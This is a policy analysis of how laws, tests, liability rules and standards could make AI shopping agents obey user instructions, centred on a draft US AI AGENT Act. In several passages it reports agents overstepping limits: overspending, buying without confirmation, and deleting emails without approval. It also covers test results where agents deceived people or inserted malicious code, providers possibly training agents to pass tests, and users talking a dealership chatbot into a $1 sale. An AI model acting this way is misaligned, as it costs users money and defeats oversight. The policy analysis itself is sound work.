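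The main rule is in section 3(g) of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from Senator Mark Warner's office. It would bar an agent from managing a user's purchases, financial accounts or settings in any way "inconsistent with the directions or reasonable expectations of the user". The agent would also have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep real-time records that the user could ask to see. No contract, terms of service or user consent could waive these duties. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that the introduced bill also contains non-waivable duties, including one to follow the user's instructions and expectations.

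The $620 payment in the flight example would clearly breach this rule, and the traveller could use the agent's records to prove it. But the draft places the duty on the agent, which is software and cannot pay compensation. The provider must take reasonable measures to make its agents comply, but their violations are attributed to it only if those violations form a "pattern or practice", which the draft does not define. One $620 mistake might have no consequences for the provider, and it is unclear whether 1,000 mistakes in a million purchases would count as a pattern or practice.

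The FTC would enforce the law and could remove a provider from a register of approved agents. A violation would count as a breach of an FTC rule, which would let the agency seek refunds for customers. But Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not allocate losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an agent exceeds its authority. The airline and the bank could probably still hold the traveller to the purchase.

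The bill also covers fewer agents than its name suggests. The draft applies only to agents that deal with online platforms that have more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in a month. An airline's website may be too small, and an agent that deletes photos from a laptop doesn't deal with a platform. The bill is written for agents that enter platforms through a separate interface. Many shopping agents instead control the user's browser and act as the user, and the bill does not address such agents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

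### The case for a mandate

Customers cannot easily judge how reliable an agent is. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), notes that a customer may not see the options an agent rejected or how it reached its decision. Price limits are easier to check, but failures may be too rare for one person to measure. It takes roughly 3,000 tasks to show that an agent fails less than once in 1,000, and someone who gives it five tasks a week would need more than 11 years to reach that number. Reviewers and consumer organisations could run such tests, as they do for cars and washing machines. That would weaken the case for a legal standard, but they would have to repeat the tests whenever a provider changed its model.

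Loyal Agents found that providers' terms also leave customers with the loss. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends*, from October 2026, describes agents as getting more data, trust and access "and even less responsibility". Providers can reply that low prices depend on limited liability. This argument for a mandate is stronger in the United States than in Europe, where consumer law already overrides many of these terms.

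Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that private lawsuits could fill the gap, even if Congress gave customers a new right to sue. When an agent steers a customer toward its developer's business partners, the customer usually doesn't notice, and each person loses little. Customers are more likely to notice a purchase over their stated limit, but the loss is often too small to justify a court case. The FTC can already act on small losses that affect many people, which supports its chairman's preference for trying existing laws first. But the agency has to learn about the losses, and providers have no general duty to report such failures.

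A coalition of global banks is also worried that shopping agents could outpace consumer protections and industry standards (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*). Banks would benefit from rules that place the cost on technology companies, but they also see disputed payments that never reach a court.

### The case against

Many instructions are ambiguous. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, adds that shoppers balance price and quality against things like status, ethics and taste, so an agent may have to infer what they want. She warns in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) that it may be hard to tell whether an agent guessed wrong honestly or favoured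 its own company.

A standard can avoid most of this difficulty by covering only explicit instructions. "At most $400", "ask before paying" and "do not delete this folder" leave little to infer. Warner's draft also protects the user's "reasonable expectations". That helps the person who booked the New York hotel, but it makes the rule much harder to test.

Agents also have good reasons to refuse some instructions. Haykel describes a case from December 2023 in which users persuaded a car dealership's chatbot to agree to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe worth about $70,000 for $1. A standard that only counted obeyed instructions would have given the chatbot a perfect score. The standard should instead count actions taken against an instruction and leave out refusals that the agent openly reports. For a company's agent, the standard would also have to exclude instructions that the customer has no right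 to give.

Another objection is that providers would train their agents to pass the test. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once authorities use it for control. In 2015, US regulators revealed that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution mainly during them. An AI provider could get a misleading result without cheating, by training its agent on tasks similar to the official ones. Regulators can keep the tasks secret, change them often and compare the results with records of real purchases, much as researchers exposed Volkswagen's deception by measuring emissions on the road.

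Goodman thinks the technology to meet the bill's requirements does not exist yet. She notes that agents' written reasoning is unreliable and that when several agents work together, it can be impossible to trace a bad outcome to one of them. Models also change quickly, so a detailed rule may soon be out of date. Colorado enacted a broad AI law in 2024, then repealed and replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect, though not necessarily because models had changed.

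Goodman herself replies that a law can push companies to develop missing techniques if the government has enough institutional capacity, for instance by supporting independent auditing. Genasci Smith and colleagues compare agents with early smartphones, whose operating systems left user data broadly open to app developers. Apple and Google gave users direct control only after several years, multiple scandals and intervention by the FTC. Much of what an instruction standard needs is also simpler than explaining a model's reasoning. An auditor needs only the instruction and the receipt to find out whether the agent in the flight example exceeded its limit.

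A mandate could also favour large companies. In Singapore, some members of IMDA's working group feared that open-ended liability would keep companies out of the market. Warner's draft would require people who run an agent only for themselves to register with the FTC, because it counts them as providers. The FTC could reduce the paperwork by letting them vouch for their own compliance, but a fixed cost for testing would still be heavier for a two-person company than for OpenAI.

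Goodman also raises a problem with the regulator. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's authority to fire members of independent commissions, so a president could pressure the FTC over which agents it registers. The draft lets private certification bodies do some of the checking. It excludes any body that gets most of its revenue from a single provider or platform, but a body funded equally by five large providers would still qualify.

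### What a test can prove

Suppose customers make one million purchases through agents that follow explicit instructions 99% of the time. The agents will disregard instructions in 10,000 purchases. If the average loss on those purchases is $40, customers lose $400,000. The 99% and the $40 are illustrative, since providers have not published real rates.

A tester needs many tasks to prove a lower breach rate. If breaches are independent and occur at rate *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 0.1%, this chance falls below 5% after 2,995 tasks. A tester who sees no breaches in about 3,000 tasks can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. The number of tasks needed for 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by *p*.

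| Breach rate to rule out | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure | Breaches in a million purchases at that rate | Loss at $40 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 300 | About 470 | 10,000 | $400,000 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,700 | 1,000 | $40,000 |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 | About 47,000 | 100 | $4,000 |

A good agent can fail such a test by chance. An agent that disregards instructions once in 2,000 tasks fails half as often as a 0.1% limit allows, but it has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. Regulators could account for this by running longer tests that allow a few failures. Otherwise, providers would have a reason to repeat the test until they passed, so they should have to report every attempt.

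The result also holds only for tasks like those in the test. A test of 3,000 grocery orders is weak evidence of how well an agent books flights, and 30 tasks repeated 100 times each provide less evidence than 3,000 different ones. Genasci Smith and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute report in which agents took unauthorised actions in 19 of 122 test cases (about 16%), including attempts to deceive real people and insert malicious code. That rate is not an estimate of how often shopping agents go wrong, because the institute was not testing shopping agents.

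Averages also don't show the size of individual losses. A rate counts a shirt that costs $5 too much the same as a $620 ticket the customer cannot use. Regulators could set stricter limits for expensive or irreversible actions, but each category would then need its own trials.

### Five ways to write the rule

The table compares five designs for a legal requirement. A law could combine several of them.

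| Design | What it requires | Who checks | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum measured rate | The agent passes a test, such as fewer than one breach in 1,000 tasks | Regulator or independent laboratory | Test tasks differ from real ones, or providers train for the test |
| Required safeguards | Ordinary code enforces spending limits, locked folders and confirmations | Auditor who tries to get past them | Many instructions do not fit into a simple rule, and people approve requests without reading them |
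| Disclosure of tested rates | The provider publishes its results and test methods | Regulator checks accuracy, while customers judge the results | Customers ignore the figures, or providers choose flattering tests |
| Loss on the provider | The provider repays losses from disregarded instructions | Customer claims, and a court or ombudsman decides disputes | Customers do not claim, or the provider cannot pay |
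| Duty of loyalty | The provider puts the user's interests before its own | Regulator or court | An honest mistake is not disloyal |

Required safeguards are the easiest to check. An auditor can set a $400 limit and try to pay $401. If ordinary code compares the two numbers, it gives the same answer every time, so the auditor can learn more from a few trials than from thousands of trials of a language model. A model can still pass the wrong limit to the code, so it is safer to have the customer enter the limit in a separate box or to show it back to them.

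The safeguards can become stricter as agents become more independent. Rida distinguishes four levels of delegation in Europe:

1. The agent prepares a decision, and the user confirms it.
2. The agent performs routine, low-risk tasks within limits the user has set, such as a maximum price.
3. The agent buys or signs on the user's behalf, and others can verify its authority.
4. The agent carries out a chain of actions across several services, with a budget, a list of approved services and a kill switch.

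Under such a scheme, an agent that renews a cheap subscription would need fewer controls than one that compares, books and pays for a holiday.

Genasci Smith and colleagues want mandatory consent only for certain high-stakes actions and sensitive areas such as financial services. They reject requiring human approval for everything because it would defeat the purpose of an agent. Limiting consent requests also reduces the risk that people will approve them out of habit. But a customer who has asked for confirmation should get it even for a purchase as small as a dozen eggs, so the law could require consent by default for serious actions and on request for the rest.

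Safeguards can still fail. OpenAI's Operator bought eggs without getting the user's confirmation, and Haykel notes that the same failure might have allowed a much larger purchase. OpenAI did not say whether ordinary code was supposed to enforce the confirmation step. If a law required only "a confirmation step", a company could comply by instructing the model to ask for confirmation. Requiring enforcement outside the model would rule out relying on that instruction alone.

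Disclosure is the least intrusive design, but the Stanford paper argues that it works only if consumers have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and an alternative if they dislike the terms. The paper is mainly concerned with conflicts of interest, but the argument also applies to failure rates. Few people would study a table of test results before buying a flight. Comparison sites, banks and insurers might, however, and the FTC could compare a published rate with a provider's advertising. The figures would be of little use unless providers used the same tests.

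Haykel describes a variation in which companies get immunity from liability in exchange for outside audits and transparency. This could encourage providers to reveal more about their failures. But the traveller would lose any claim for the $620, so such a bargain would need another source of compensation.

### Making the provider pay

Under the fourth design, the provider would reimburse the traveller even if it had not been careless. Existing strict liability for defective products mostly excludes such purely financial losses. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. In the flight example, that is probably the provider, because it can block payments above a typed limit for every customer at once.

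The cost of reimbursing customers depends on how often the agent fails to follow instructions. If it follows them for 99% of purchases and each failure loses the customer an average of $40, reimbursement costs 40 cents per purchase. For someone who makes five purchases a week, this comes to $104 a year, a large share of a $240 subscription. At 99.9% adherence, the annual cost falls to $10.40. A provider that had to reimburse customers would therefore save almost $94 a year on this customer by making the agent more reliable, even if no regulator had set a minimum adherence rate. It would probably pass some of the remaining cost on through higher prices.

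Such a rule also needs limits. Some customers who regret a purchase might falsely claim to have given an instruction, though the provider's records would usually settle the matter. One serious failure might bankrupt a small provider that had no insurance. Customers would still have to claim their money unless the provider had to issue refunds automatically when its records showed a payment above a limit. Haykel also discusses no-fault compensation schemes, which can pay victims quickly without establishing who was to blame. These would protect customers of bankrupt providers, but a fund that charged every company the same amount would give companies little reason to improve.

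Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, propose a private standard called the Agentic Risk Standard. They come from Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and two companies involved in agent payments. They argue that better training can reduce the probability of failure but never remove it, while users need a guarantee before they trust an agent with valuable assets. Their standard specifies who holds the money, when they release it and who pays if the agent fails, rather than trying to change the model's behaviour.

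The user and the provider first sign an agreement that states the task, its limits and how they will judge success. What happens next depends on the type of job:

- If the user risks only the fee, for example for a slide presentation, the money goes into escrow, meaning that a third party holds it. The provider gets the fee only after someone has verified the work.
- If the agent has to handle the user's money before anyone can check the result, an underwriter can also insure the job. The underwriter estimates the risk, charges a premium, and may require the provider to deposit collateral, which the provider loses if a covered failure occurs.

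The flight booking is a job of the second type. The agreement would record the $400 limit, the refundable fare and the confirmation, and a $620 payment would entitle the traveller to compensation on the agreed terms. At the rates in the earlier example, a premium covering only the expected loss would be 40 cents, and the underwriter would add its costs and profit. The arrangement is excessive for a dozen eggs, but might be worthwhile for a large currency exchange. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an agent that is supposed to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars but loses it on an unauthorised bet.

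Someone still has to decide whether the agent did its job, which is easy when the customer set a price limit but could lead to a dispute when the customer asked for a "quiet" hotel. The underwriter also needs to know how often agents fail, and Lichtenberg reports that the researchers see accurate pricing of the risk as the main bottleneck. According to *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), companies and insurers have not yet clearly assigned, priced or transferred the losses that agents cause. Mandatory disclosure of failure rates would help underwriters even if no consumer read the figures.

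The standard is open source, but nobody has to use it. A provider whose terms make customers bear losses has little reason to adopt it unless customers demand protection or a law makes the provider responsible.

### Loyalty and obedience

Lawyers, doctors and trustees are fiduciaries, which means that they must put the interests of the people they serve before their own. Genasci Smith and colleagues want to apply a similar duty of loyalty to companies that develop or supply AI agents, starting in regulated areas such as healthcare and finance. They would impose four obligations:

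1. Disclose commercial relationships, such as referral fees, that could influence the agent's decisions.
2. Do not steer users toward the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine their interests.
3. Use the data the agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
4. Obtain the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions.

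They think courts are unlikely to create this duty on their own. Existing agency law requires the principal to have direct control over the agent, which customers do not have over a provider. This weakens a traveller's argument that the provider is already their legal agent. They propose a statute modelled on the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, which makes people who manage US pension plans fiduciaries only to the extent that they perform certain functions.

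A duty of loyalty works well against steering. If a travel agent program books an expensive hotel because the hotel pays the program's provider a commission, the provider has been disloyal, even if the customer never set a price limit. But if the agent pays $620 because of a software error and the provider earns nothing extra, the provider may have been careless without being disloyal. For human agents, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, has one rule for following instructions and another for taking reasonable care, both separate from the duty of loyalty.

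Of the four Stanford obligations, only the consent requirement would clearly help with an honest mistake. Senator Mark Warner's draft bill covers more. His office (2026) describes it as imposing "a duty of loyalty", but it also requires agents to act consistently with the user's directions and with reasonable care.

The draft prohibits actions that will cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm and actions inconsistent with the user's directions. These duties can conflict, for example when a customer orders an agent to put all their savings into a new cryptocurrency. The agent could decline and explain why, but the draft does not specify which duty comes first, and the customer cannot waive either. Ordinary spending limits do not create this conflict, because an agent that follows them also protects the customer's money.

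### Technical standards

A law could leave the details to a standards body. The most relevant work in the United States is at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency whose standards are mostly voluntary. In February 2026, it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards, protocols developed by the technical community, and research. NIST also planned listening sessions with the finance, healthcare and education sectors on the problems of using agents in practice, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

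NIST's first major document was a concept paper about how to identify agents and control what they may do. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. One candidate is OAuth, which lets an application have limited access to an account without the user's password. The public could comment on the paper until 2 April. The work was still under way in late October, when NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a series on the subject.

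These projects address an agent's identity and permissions, not whether it follows instructions, but permissions could make some instructions enforceable. Genasci Smith and colleagues recommend credentials that expire quickly and cover only one task. Before accepting an order, a merchant or bank could check who the user is, which company controls the agent and what the user has authorised. Merchants usually cannot make these checks when an agent uses the customer's own login.

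The World Wide Web Consortium, the OpenID Foundation and the Decentralized Identity Foundation also have groups working on agents' identity, but companies do not have to follow their recommendations. Authorisation is optional in the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic created and many agents use to connect to other services. Warner's draft would give NIST 180 days to identify or develop standards for limited, revocable permissions and records of agents' actions. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that the draft would not force providers to use those standards, and suggest making compliance a condition of registration with the FTC.

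Lichtenberg reports that FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, warned the firms in its 2026 oversight report about agents that act "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority". The warning does not set an acceptable failure rate.

A standard can't specify a sensible failure rate without data. To collect some, the Stanford proposal would have Congress require companies to tell the FTC when a consumer's agent takes unauthorised action, causes financial damage or departs from instructions in a major and harmful way. It cites a Meta security researcher who reported in February 2026 that her agent, the open-source assistant OpenClaw, had deleted emails from her inbox, although she had told it to recommend deletions and wait for her approval. Her case became public because she posted about it. Under the proposal, a company might have to report a similar failure even if the customer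 told nobody.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published in November, shows that such a system would need more groundwork. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI. The workshop, held in May with more than 400 attendees, covered attacks on AI systems as well as harm from malfunctions and unintended actions. NIST's list of future work includes collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents, and clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, the companies that deploy their models, and users.
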